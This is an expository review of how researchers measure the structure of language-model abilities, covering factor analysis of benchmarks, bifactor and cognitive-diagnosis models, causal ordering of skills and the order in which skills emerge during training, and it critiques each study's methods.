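Correlations between benchmarks give some support to a single scale. Epoch AI took fewer than 20 benchmarks and compared how each pair ranked the models they had in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding were entirely separate skills, the second number would be close to zero. However, some pairs may have had as few as five models in common.

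Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, then the best weighted sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, captured about half the variance, with positive weights on all the benchmarks that contributed most. The second captured barely more variance than it would in random data, and the rest looked like noise.

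Models score high on the second component if they are good at acting on their own, for instance by operating a computer, but relatively weak at visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". The analysis may have missed other dimensions. Epoch filled in the many missing scores with estimates from the nearest cases in the data, which could make an unusual model look more ordinary than it is.

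### Weak and strong models in one table

A general factor can explain most of the variation in scores just because a table contains both weak and strong models. Here are invented scores for eight models on two tests.

| Model | Calculating | Setting up |
|---|---|---|
| Weak 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Weak 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Weak 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Weak 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Strong 2 | 70 | 90 |
| Strong 3 | 90 | 70 |
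| Strong 4 | 90 | 90 |

The two tests are uncorrelated among the four weak models and among the four strong ones. Across all eight, the correlation is 0.90 and the first component captures 95% of the variance. This general factor comes entirely from the gap between the two groups. If we drop the weak models, the first component captures only 50% of the variance, the lowest possible value with two tests.

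Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured this effect on real benchmarks. Wang, an independent researcher, used a quantity called effective dimensionality:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance that one component captures. If one component captures everything, d is 1. If all components capture the same amount, d equals the number of benchmarks. For the eight invented models, the λ's are 1.9 and 0.1, so d is 4/3.62, or 1.1. For the four strong models both λ's are 1, so d is 2.

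Wang compared d for all the models in each of three collections with d for the half with the highest average scores. Two collections come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and the third comes from LiveBench, a set of tests that includes coding and language.

| Collection | Benchmarks | Models | d, all models | d, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
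| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

In all three collections, the stronger models' results have more dimensions. Some of this increase may come from the way Wang selected the models. If we keep only the strong models in the invented table that average at least 80, Strong 1 drops out and the correlation between the two tests falls from 0 to −0.5. A model that does worse on one test now meets the cutoff only if it does better on the other, so the selection creates a trade-off between the tests.

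The general factor often shrinks among the best models, but not always. In Epoch's data on 49 leading models and a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, d fell from 7.12 for the whole group to 5.71 for the strongest models. Those 49 models were all strong to begin with, so selecting the strongest narrowed the range of ability less. Smaller samples also produce larger accidental correlations, which lower d.

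This matters most to people choosing between the best models. Wang split the 12 benchmarks into two random halves 500 times and ranked the stronger models on each half. In 92% of the splits, different models ranked first on the two halves. An average over many benchmarks can separate a weak model from a strong one quite reliably, but the order of two leading models may depend on which benchmarks the evaluator included.

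### Release dates and the general factor over time

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so mixing old and new models has the same effect as mixing weak and strong ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order. If a benchmark has results only for recent models, its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

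Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with complete results for 19 models on five of them. In these complete results, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark and kept only how far each model was above or below what its release date predicted. The first component still explained 77%. Models that were good for their time at one benchmark were usually good for their time at the others, so release date doesn't fully explain why the scores rise and fall together.

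Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the following months. It explained 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived.

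The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm the change statistically. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because scores from so few models can't vary in many independent ways. The 64% is therefore almost no evidence about how strong the general factor was in that period.

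Krakauer's view that the general factor had been hiding opposed groups of skills has a similar weakness. After he subtracted that factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores after the subtraction must add up to about zero. When five quantities add up to zero and vary by similar amounts, their average correlation is about −1/4, so the average would be close to −0.24 whatever skills the models had.

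The differences between pairs could still be informative. Hard mathematics and hard science questions stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school word problems and programming (0.53). However, the first correlation fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, so it is unreliable evidence of a lasting group of skills.

### The choice of tests and the effect of averaging

A factor analysis can't find a skill that none of its tests measure. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor depends mainly on four tasks, three of which directly score how well a model predicts text. Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard has no such task, so no analysis of its six benchmarks could find that factor, however many models it included. This is one reason the number of factors an analysis finds depends on the tests as well as the models.

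Averaging the items in each benchmark also makes a general factor look stronger. Suppose any two items have a correlation of only 0.1, whether or not they belong to the same benchmark. A general factor then explains about 10% of the variance in the answers to individual items. But if the same answers are averaged within two benchmarks of 100 items each, the two averages have a correlation of 0.92, because the parts specific to each item mostly cancel out.

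If a benchmark mixes calculation with setting up, averaging can also hide the difference between M1 and M2, the two models with opposite weaknesses. An analyst who starts from average scores can't recover it.

### A general ability plus specific ones

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the answers to individual items instead. They studied over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks, which covered instruction-following, hard mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning about long stories, broad knowledge and a mixture of difficult tasks. They repeatedly drew samples of items, fitted six possible structures to each sample and averaged the results. RMSEA again measures misfit, and AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers left out of the fitting.

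| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| An ability for each benchmark, all influenced by a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| An ability for each benchmark, correlated in any way | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated specific one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the specific abilities allowed to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

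A single ability already predicts well. Six unrelated abilities predict better, but they have the largest misfit because they can't explain why results on different benchmarks are correlated. The most flexible structure, in the last row, reproduces these correlations best but predicts much worse, which suggests that it fits chance patterns in the sample.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, called a bifactor model. In this model, the probability of a right answer on an item from benchmark k is

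P = σ(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b),

where θ₀ is the general ability, θₖ is the ability specific to that benchmark, and b is higher for harder items. Two models can have the same chance of success on an item, one because of a high general ability and the other because it is unusually good at that benchmark.

Larger models had clearly higher general ability, and this relationship was very stable across samples. Among the specific abilities, only broad knowledge also rose substantially with size. Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format were much stronger in the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark (by 1.82 units on the latent scale). They were weaker in the ability specific to story reasoning (by 1.03 units), although that estimate was less stable. These comparisons don't prove that the tuning caused either difference, because the finished models may differ in other ways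 too.

The seven factors are probably not the real list of skills. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned the items to benchmarks, the flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark labels are only a partial guide to which items belong together. Every structure also left some pairs of items more closely related than it could explain. Many leaderboard entries are slightly changed copies of the same few base models, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than 4,000 independently trained models would.

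### Profiles of dozens of skills

A developer still learns little about what to train next from a specific ability for each benchmark. Two groups have used cognitive diagnosis to estimate much more detailed profiles. Both needed a Q-matrix, which they built in very different ways.

Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, relied on human experts. Their system, FinCDM, tests knowledge of 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy examination, such as leases and fixed assets. An associate professor of finance, a master's student and an undergraduate wrote three questions for each concept, 210 in all. For each question, the two who hadn't written it independently labelled the concepts it tested, and all three discussed any disagreement. Kuang and colleagues then gave the questions to 30 models. Their method expresses the response matrix and the Q-matrix through a shared set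 of latent skills, and uses these to calculate how well each model knows each concept.

Models with higher total scores sometimes master fewer concepts. GLM4 had mastered 40 of the 70 concepts with an accuracy of 63%, while a version of ByteDance's Doubao had mastered only 34 with an accuracy of 84%. GLM4's knowledge may be concentrated in certain concepts, but three questions are very few for judging each one. Under DINA with a slip of 0.10, a guess of 0.20 and a 50% prior chance of mastery, two right answers out of three raise that chance to 72%, and three raise it to 99%. FinCDM counts a concept as mastered when the estimated chance is above 90%. It uses a different method from DINA and can borrow information from other concepts, but the example shows how much can depend on a single answer.

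Kuang and colleagues didn't check the profiles on new questions. Their method reconstructed the models' answers with an AUC of 0.987, but it had been fitted to those same answers, so the figure measures fit and not prediction. They also confirmed that Claude 3.5, which the method had judged to lack two concepts, had failed all six questions on them, but the diagnosis was based on those six questions. Five auditing experts who looked at the questions mostly agreed about which concepts they tested. This supports the Q-matrix, but it can't show whether Claude 3.5 would fail other questions on the same concepts.

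Experts can't easily label thousands of items, so Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, made a first version of the Q-matrix from the text of the questions. They worked with competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model converts each problem and its solution into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
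2. A clustering program groups similar problems, which gave 28 groups.
3. Another language model suggests the skill that each group needs, and the researchers check the suggestion against the group's keywords.
4. The DINA model estimates the skill profiles and revises the Q-matrix together. The first version counts as probably right, and the models' answers can overrule it.

One problem asks for the shortest distance from a point to a curve. Based on its text alone, it was labeled "range of functions". Using the answers as well added the label "solve equations", a skill the solution does require.

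The final analysis covered 2,765 models and 903 problems. Liu and colleagues had removed models and problems with success rates below 5%, because they carried little information about skills. This may explain why models built on LLaMA 2 were more accurate on average than those built on the newer LLaMA 3. The filter may have removed most of the weak LLaMA 2 models, leaving only unusually good ones.

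The estimates also raise doubts about what "mastery" means, because in the fitted model a test taker with every skill a problem requires still fails it about half the time. This high slip rate suggests that the problems require something outside the 28 skills, or that models have these skills to different degrees. In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 items and 3,000 test takers, the method got 98% of individual skills right but only 61% of complete profiles. Those simulations assumed that DINA was correct and used a slip rate of 0.30.

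Ranking the models by their average mastery of the 28 skills gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the profiles. But we would also expect a high correlation if the models differed in only one ability. A better test would be to hold out some of the problems and check whether a model's profile predicts its answers to them better than its overall accuracy does. The paper's main text doesn't report such a test.

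### The case for one scale and the case for several

A single scale works well for comparing models that differ a lot. Epoch uses one to compare models released years apart that have never taken the same test. In Hardy and colleagues' comparison, one ability alone reached an AUC of 0.90, and adding six specific abilities raised it only to 0.95. Krakauer still found a general factor after removing the time trend, so the factor reflects more than progress over time. Each skill added to a profile has to be estimated from fewer answers, so one well-measured number can be more useful than 28 uncertain ones for tracking overall progress.

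Several scales are more useful than one when a decision depends on how models of similar overall ability differ. Claude models did relatively well at computer tasks and relatively badly at advanced mathematics, a contrast that the ECI can't represent because it is a single scale. In two separate studies, of models from different years, instruction tuning was associated with gains in some abilities and losses in others. Even the ranking of the top models depends on which score is used. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by estimated general ability instead of leaderboard average, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of the top tenth kept their place in that group.

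The bifactor model includes both a general ability, for broad comparisons, and specific abilities where the answers support them. The evidence for a strong general factor and a few smaller ones is fairly good, but the evidence for dozens of separate skills is much weaker, because neither FinCDM nor the embedding method has shown that its profiles predict new answers. Methods that aim to predict results on new tasks, such as the structured capabilities model and ADeLe, test extra skills more strictly, since adding a skill is justified only if it improves the predictions.

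### What a factor leaves open about mechanism and order

Epoch describes two explanations for the general factor, and benchmark scores would look almost the same under either. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

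The difference matters for early warning. In the deep world, a hazardous ability could rise along with the general scale even if nobody trained models for it. In the contingent world, it would rise only if developers trained for it or for something close to it. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual, which no developer has trained for, still follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily build such a benchmark because they don't know what the models were trained on.

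A general factor can also appear when tests share some of the skills they need. Suppose four tests draw on eight unrelated skills, and each test score is the sum of six skills, with each test leaving out a separate pair. Any two tests then share four skills, so their correlation is 4/6, or 0.67. The first component explains 75% of the variance in the four scores, although the example contains no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed this kind of explanation for human intelligence in 1916. Krakauer looks for a shared mechanism in AI models by checking whether the same benchmarks group together from one period to the next. Stable groups would be consistent with a shared mechanism, but they could also result from developers using similar training data year after year.

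Factor analysis can't show whether a model learned to calculate before it learned to solve word problems, or whether one skill requires the other, because it relies on correlations, which are the same in both directions. A large loading means that results on a test follow the factor closely, not that the skill being tested is more basic.

Factor analysis may miss the most basic skills, because it works only with differences between test takers. For example, word problems require understanding ordinary sentences. If every model in a collection can do that, they will all get the same score on a test of it, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. To detect such a prerequisite, researchers need models that lack it, such as much weaker models or checkpoints from early in training.

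## Inferring which skill comes first from finished models

Correlations alone don't show which of two skills influences the other. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the direction from more than 1,500 finished models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They concluded that general problem solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. Their method relies on most of these models being modified copies of a few others.

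### The base model as a common cause

Most entries on the leaderboard began as a base model, such as Llama-3-8B, which a company trained on a huge amount of text and released. Other people fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further on their own data, and uploaded the result. Jin and colleagues identified the base model of 3,360 of the 4,576 entries, mainly from names and sizes.

A strong base model raises the scores of all models built from it on every test. Suppose the models built from one base model average 60 on a first test and 50 on a second, and those built from another average 40 and 30. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and the two scores are uncorrelated. If the groups are equally large, the pooled scores still have a correlation of 0.80. Fine-tuning a model to do better on the first test would leave its second score unchanged, but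 an analyst might conclude from the correlation that the first skill helps with the second. The base model is a confounder, a common cause of both scores. Comparing each model only with others from the same base model removes its effect.

Base models also differ in how their descendants' scores vary together. Jin and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the scores of the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. Five gave nearly the same three main components, while Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B gave different ones. In another test, they left three benchmarks fully visible, hid some of the other scores of Qwen2.5-14B's descendants, and estimated the hidden scores from the rest. They tried 20 choices of the three benchmarks, and in 19 of them, using only that base model's descendants gave smaller errors than using the whole leaderboard.

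### From scores to an order

The method, Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA), starts by assuming that a model's six benchmark scores, x, are mixtures of a few hidden skills, z:

x = Gz.

The table of weights G is the same for every base model. Jin and colleagues chose three skills because three components captured 97% of the variance across the leaderboard.

They also assume that the skills influence one another in a fixed order:

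z₁ = s₁ε₁
z₂ = w₁₂z₁ + s₂ε₂
z₃ = w₁₃z₁ + w₂₃z₂ + s₃ε₃.

Each ε (epsilon) is a source, something that changes one skill directly, such as a particular kind of fine-tuning data. The sources should be independent. The weights w and s can differ between base models, but the order of the skills must be the same.

HCA then uses independent component analysis to estimate the sources separately for each base model's descendants. Unlike factor analysis, this method can determine the directions of the axes, because it uses the full distribution of the data and not only the correlations. If the sources don't follow bell curves, only one set of axes makes them independent.

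The analysis infers which skill comes first by comparing results across base models. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one test perfectly measures instruction following (I) and another perfectly measures maths (M). Among one base model's descendants, M equals 0.3I plus a source specific to maths, and among another's, it equals 0.6I plus such a source. The analysis recovers the sources I and M − 0.3I for the first base model, and I and M − 0.6I for the second. The formula I is the same in both, so instruction following comes first. If maths influenced instruction following instead, M would be the unchanged formula. The comparison can't determine the order if the weight is the same for every base model.

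Independent component analysis returns the sources in no particular order. With three sources and four base models, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 ways to arrange them. HCA tries them all and keeps the arrangement with the smallest misfit.

If the assumed order were exactly right, the recovered sources would be independent, but in practice each contains a little of the others. The misfit is the average share of a source's variance that comes from the other sources, taken for the base model where this share is largest. The final analysis used two Llama base models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, together with two Qwen ones, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. It had a misfit of 0.04. Jin and colleagues also considered Qwen2-7B but left it out because the misfit was smaller without it. The fit looked worse on a second measure, with the formulas implied by the shared order differing by 16–23% from those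 that independent component analysis had found for each base model.

### The order and the names of the skills

The estimated weights show how much a one-unit rise in an earlier skill raises a later one directly.

| Base model | General → instructions | General → maths | Instructions → maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
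| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

For Llama-3-8B's descendants, one more unit of general problem solving adds 0.06 units of maths directly and 0.75 units (2.76 × 0.27) through instruction following. The small direct effect is surprising, since hard maths problems require reasoning however well a model follows instructions.

HCA returns only numbers, so Jin and colleagues named the skills after the benchmarks that matched them best. The first skill best matches scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The second best matches IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a length limit. The third is almost identical to the score on the hardest problems in MATH. These matches partly reflect a choice by Jin and colleagues. Adding multiples of the earlier skills to a later one would fit the data equally well, and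 they picked the version closest to a single benchmark.

"Instruction following" is the least well-supported of the skill names. The formula for that skill gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 and MATH a weight of 0.77, so a model that improved only on MATH would also count as better at instruction following. The arrow from instruction following to maths starts from a quantity that already includes the maths score.

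### A check by fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues tested this arrow, from instruction following to maths, by fine-tuning several base models on roughly 500 examples made up of IFEval's own instructions and answers written by GPT-4. If instruction following influences maths, MATH scores should rise too. Each prediction below is a model's gain on IFEval multiplied by its weight from the previous table. This treats the hidden skill as if it were on IFEval's scale.

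| Base model | IFEval gain (points) | Predicted MATH gain | Observed MATH gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 10 | 3 |

Both Qwen models improved by half the predicted amount or less, and Llama-3-8B didn't improve at all. Gemma-2-9B, which was not in the final analysis, gained 47 points on IFEval and lost one on MATH. In a blog post of the same title (2025), the researchers list Llama-3-8B among the models they fine-tuned and report a "non-negligible gain" in maths, but the results support this only for Qwen. The models had practised on the test's own instructions, so their IFEval gains probably overstate how much better they became at following instructions in general. If the true gain was smaller, the graph would predict a smaller effect on maths, which would be closer to the results.

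On average, the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models scored 6, 10 and 26 points higher on MATH than the same three base models. Jin and colleagues excluded models specialised in maths, but the developers of the rest may still have trained them on some maths.

The first arrow, from general problem solving to instruction following, had no such check. Fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard barely improved results even on that benchmark itself. No one tested the reverse direction either, by training a model on maths and checking whether its instruction following stayed the same. Jin and colleagues say that maths training often damages other skills, which makes this test hard to do cleanly.

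### What an arrow means

An arrow in this graph means that raising one skill would raise another on average, not that the later skill is impossible without the earlier one. The skills' effects add together, so one skill can compensate for another. Among Llama-3-8B's descendants, a ten-point drop in instruction following lowers maths by 2.7 points, and better maths training can make up for that loss.

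The arrow also does not show that instruction following is easier than maths or appears before it, because all the models were already finished when they were tested.

Instruction following may raise maths scores without improving mathematical ability. MATH requires the final answer in a set format, so a model that solves the problem but ignores the format can lose the point. Jin and colleagues warn that some gains in maths after fine-tuning may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematics. In that case, instruction following helps a model show its mathematical ability on this test, and a scoring program that accepted more formats would weaken the arrow from instruction following to maths.

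### How well the order holds up

Bad fine-tuning can make a model worse at nearly everything, and such failures could make general ability appear to influence every other skill. When Jin and colleagues removed the models that scored below their own base model on average, they found the same overall pattern, but the misfit rose from 0.04 to 0.13. They think this happened because scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro varied much less among the remaining models. The estimated influence of instruction following on maths had the same sign for all four base models before the removal, but afterwards it was positive for two and negative for two, which is hard to reconcile with a stable influence. The selection itself may have contributed, since keeping only models above a certain average can create trade-offs between tests.

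When the researchers added two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first skill changed to represent a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised abilities such as instruction following. The other two skills stayed much the same, and instruction following had a positive influence on maths for all six base models. The researchers conclude that the first arrow is sensitive to the choice of base models and the second is more robust.

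They also use this result to answer the concern that the graph might reflect which models people choose to fine-tune. People fine-tune Qwen models especially often, probably because the gains are large and easy to see. The answer seems only partly convincing, because the two additions come from the same two model families as before. Two skills can also have a common cause among the descendants of a single base model. For example, a popular training recipe that combines instruction data with worked maths problems will raise both scores together. HCA assumes that direct effects on different skills are independent, so the recipe's effect may appear in the graph as an influence of one skill on the other.

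HCA also requires the skills to form a single order in which every earlier skill can influence every later one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive. Two skills might be correlated without either influencing the other, and both might influence a third.

The most worrying result came when Jin and colleagues applied HCA to elementary, high-school and college maths questions from MMLU, an older test of broad knowledge, using three other base models. The misfit was only 0.02, lower than in the main analysis, but the inferred order put college maths first, before the skills corresponding to elementary and high-school maths. The researchers call this counterintuitive. A small misfit is therefore weak evidence that HCA has found an order in which the skills build on one another. An analysis of the leaderboard's previous version gave a more plausible order, from truthfulness to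 general reasoning to maths. Like the main result, it puts maths after general reasoning.

### Guttman and Mokken scaling

If one skill is a prerequisite for another, rather than just helping with it on average, no model should pass the later item while failing the earlier one, apart from slips and guesses. Items that follow this pattern all the way from easiest to hardest form a Guttman scale. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) gives the example of a maths scale from counting to division, where anyone who has mastered an item has also mastered all the items below it.

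Real answers always contain exceptions, so psychometricians compare their number with the number expected by chance. One measure, Loevinger's H, is

H = 1 − observed exceptions / expected exceptions.

In the earlier example of 100 models and two items, two models passed the harder item and failed the easier one, when chance would have produced 12. H is therefore 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. Mokken scaling uses H to find sets of items that order test takers consistently. A high H can't show whether one skill is a prerequisite for the other or both items depend on a single ability, since both explanations fit the example.

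AI researchers have used these ideas to find faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, calculated a related coefficient and two other measures for nine benchmarks. They flagged questions whose results didn't rise and fall with the rest, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of those flagged. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, developed new measures for the same purpose, based on how well success on one question predicts success on another.

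Both methods assume that a benchmark mainly measures one ability. A question that models fail in an unusual pattern therefore looks defective, but it may be sound and require a separate skill. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations can arise this way. An evaluator who deletes every flagged question without reading it could remove the questions that distinguish one skill from another.

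### Knowledge spaces

No published study seems to have inferred a knowledge space, or a Guttman or Mokken ordering of skills, from AI models' answers alone. Steiner and Hochweber used knowledge spaces, but to grade language models' teaching advice. The closest attempt is *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026), which took the prerequisites from New York State's mathematics standards and checked whether models' answers fit them. It compared eight language models with 18,066 students on 4,118 maths questions.

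For each question that a student or model answered correctly, Cui and colleagues calculated the share of its prerequisite questions that the same student or model also answered correctly. If success on a question were unrelated to success on its prerequisites, and the prerequisites were of average difficulty, this share would equal overall accuracy.

| Test taker | Accuracy | Prerequisites passed |
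|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% |

For the three strongest models in the table, passing a question is almost no evidence that they passed its prerequisites. Students passed every prerequisite for 72.7% of the questions they answered correctly, against 48.2% for the best model, Qwen3-Next-80B. But a student who attempted only a few of the prerequisites is more likely to have passed all the ones they attempted, so this comparison may overstate the students' advantage.

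GPT-4.1-mini labelled each question with the concepts it needed, and its labels were correct for 79% of the 400 questions that the researchers checked. When they analysed only correctly labelled questions, the gap between students and models stayed about the same size. Cui and colleagues argue that mathematical prerequisites should apply to any reliable reasoner, because a model that can do 3 × 3 but not 3 + 3 has probably memorised the answer. This argument is persuasive for addition and multiplication, but some orderings in teaching standards were chosen for convenience, and it is not incoherent for a model to violate those.

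Cui and colleagues also tested whether showing a model prerequisites helps it solve a problem. They put three solved examples before each question. Solved prerequisite questions raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, no more than random examples did, and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.6 points. Examples that used the same skill as the question, or looked similar to it, helped more. The result for prerequisite questions is weak evidence against the prerequisites, because a model that already has the earlier skill gains little from being shown it again.

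Finally, they checked whether stronger models pass everything that weaker ones pass, as they would on a Guttman scale. On a measure where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the stronger model passes every question the weaker one passes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.38. For groups of weaker and stronger students, the overlap was almost complete. The comparison favours the students, though, because each group counted as knowing a question if more than half of its answers were right. Averaging over thousands of students removes individual slips and guesses, which remain in each model's results.

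## Watching the order of skills during training

Researchers have to test a model's training checkpoints to find out which of two skills it acquired first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with 91 small tasks to test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, different models acquire skills in much the same order, and acquire the parts of a task before the whole, although nobody arranges the training text to teach them that way.

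### Simple and composite tasks

Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French or adding two small numbers. The other 38 are composites, which chain two or three operations. One composite asks for the "-ing" form in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". The researchers know the parts of each composite because they built it, whereas with school questions somebody has to judge which skills each question needs. They add that this describes the tasks' design, and that a model may get from "run" to "RUNNING" in a different way.

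The text lists nine openly available models: three versions of OLMo 2, one of OLMo 3, three of Pythia, plus Amber and Crystal. The smallest has 410 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the largest has 13 billion. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each, all from the first trillion tokens of training. They put the gap between checkpoints at roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. The 20 billion figure is about right only for Pythia, whose training ended after 300 billion tokens. The gap matters because two skills that appear between the same two checkpoints get the same date.

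A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy on it exceeds a threshold, 80% in the main analysis. Models first learn to copy text and answer simple pronoun questions, then to change letters to capitals and back. Next they learn to produce plurals and "-ing" forms, and then to translate. They learn multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks last, if at all.

### How closely the models agree

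Liu and colleagues compared pairs of models by calculating the Spearman correlation between the two models' emergence orders, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations range from 0.64 to 0.93 and average 0.81. Amber trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on much more code, yet their orders correlate at 0.87. This suggests that the order stays similar even when the training text changes considerably.

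The main table of correlations includes a tenth model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters that the text never mentions. The table therefore has 45 correlations, one for each pair of models, while the appendix has 36, the number of pairs among nine models. The appendix gives similar averages for fixed thresholds, so the extra model hardly affects the conclusion.

The choice of threshold affects it much more.

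| When a task counts as learned | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Accuracy above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

Liu and colleagues think relative thresholds, the last two in the table, are misleading. If a weak model never gets beyond 10% on a task, it reaches half its best score at 5%, when it can barely do the task. A fixed threshold means the same thing for every model, and Liu and colleagues suggest it marks the point where the underlying computation starts to work.

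That is reasonable, but fixed thresholds may also exaggerate the agreement. Tasks that a model never passes all share last place in its order. Suppose two models pass the same 50 of 100 tasks in unrelated orders, and neither passes the other 50. The correlation between their orders is still 0.86, because the same 50 tasks are in last place for both. With only 20 unpassed tasks, it would be 0.48. Under a relative threshold, models eventually pass almost every task, so this source of agreement nearly disappears. A correlation among only the tasks that both models passed would show how much of the 0.81 reflects the order of learning, but the study doesn't include one.

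### When a composite comes before its parts

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than any of its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part (a weak inversion), and in three it came before both (a strong inversion).

We can't tell what the 76 cases are. There are only 38 composites, and counting each one once per model would give 342 cases across nine models. Although 76 is twice 38, the cases can't be pairs of a composite and one of its parts, because a strong inversion involves two parts and counts as one case. The cases may come from a subset of the models or tasks, so we can't treat 54 out of 76, or 71%, as the rate for all the models.

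If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order with no ties, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, so 71% and 4% are far from chance. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts ties and composites that a model never passes in favour of the hypothesis. Most composites that involve spelling a word backwards stayed near 0% throughout training, so they could hardly come before their parts.

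Arithmetic also biases the results toward the hypothesis. If a model is right 85% of the time on each of two parts, and its errors are independent, it will get about 72% on the composite. The parts then pass the 80% threshold and the composite fails, even if the model learned all three at the same time. Combining two steps also makes a task harder, and models tend to learn hard tasks late, whatever those tasks depend on. A useful control would be to match each part with an unrelated task of the same difficulty and check whether composites come after their own parts more reliably than after the matched tasks.

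The inversions could have several causes, and they have very different implications for a claim about prerequisites.

- The model may have a shortcut. One composite asks for a word's first letter after reversing it, which is simply the last letter of the original word. A model can pass it without being able to reverse anything.
- The test of the part may be a bad one. All three strong inversions involve taking a first letter. The simple version of that task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so a model may be able to take the first letter of a word and still fail the test of the part.
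- The result may be luck. The test for turning letters into capitals has only 26 items. A model whose true accuracy is 70% has a 16% chance of scoring above 80% on such a test.
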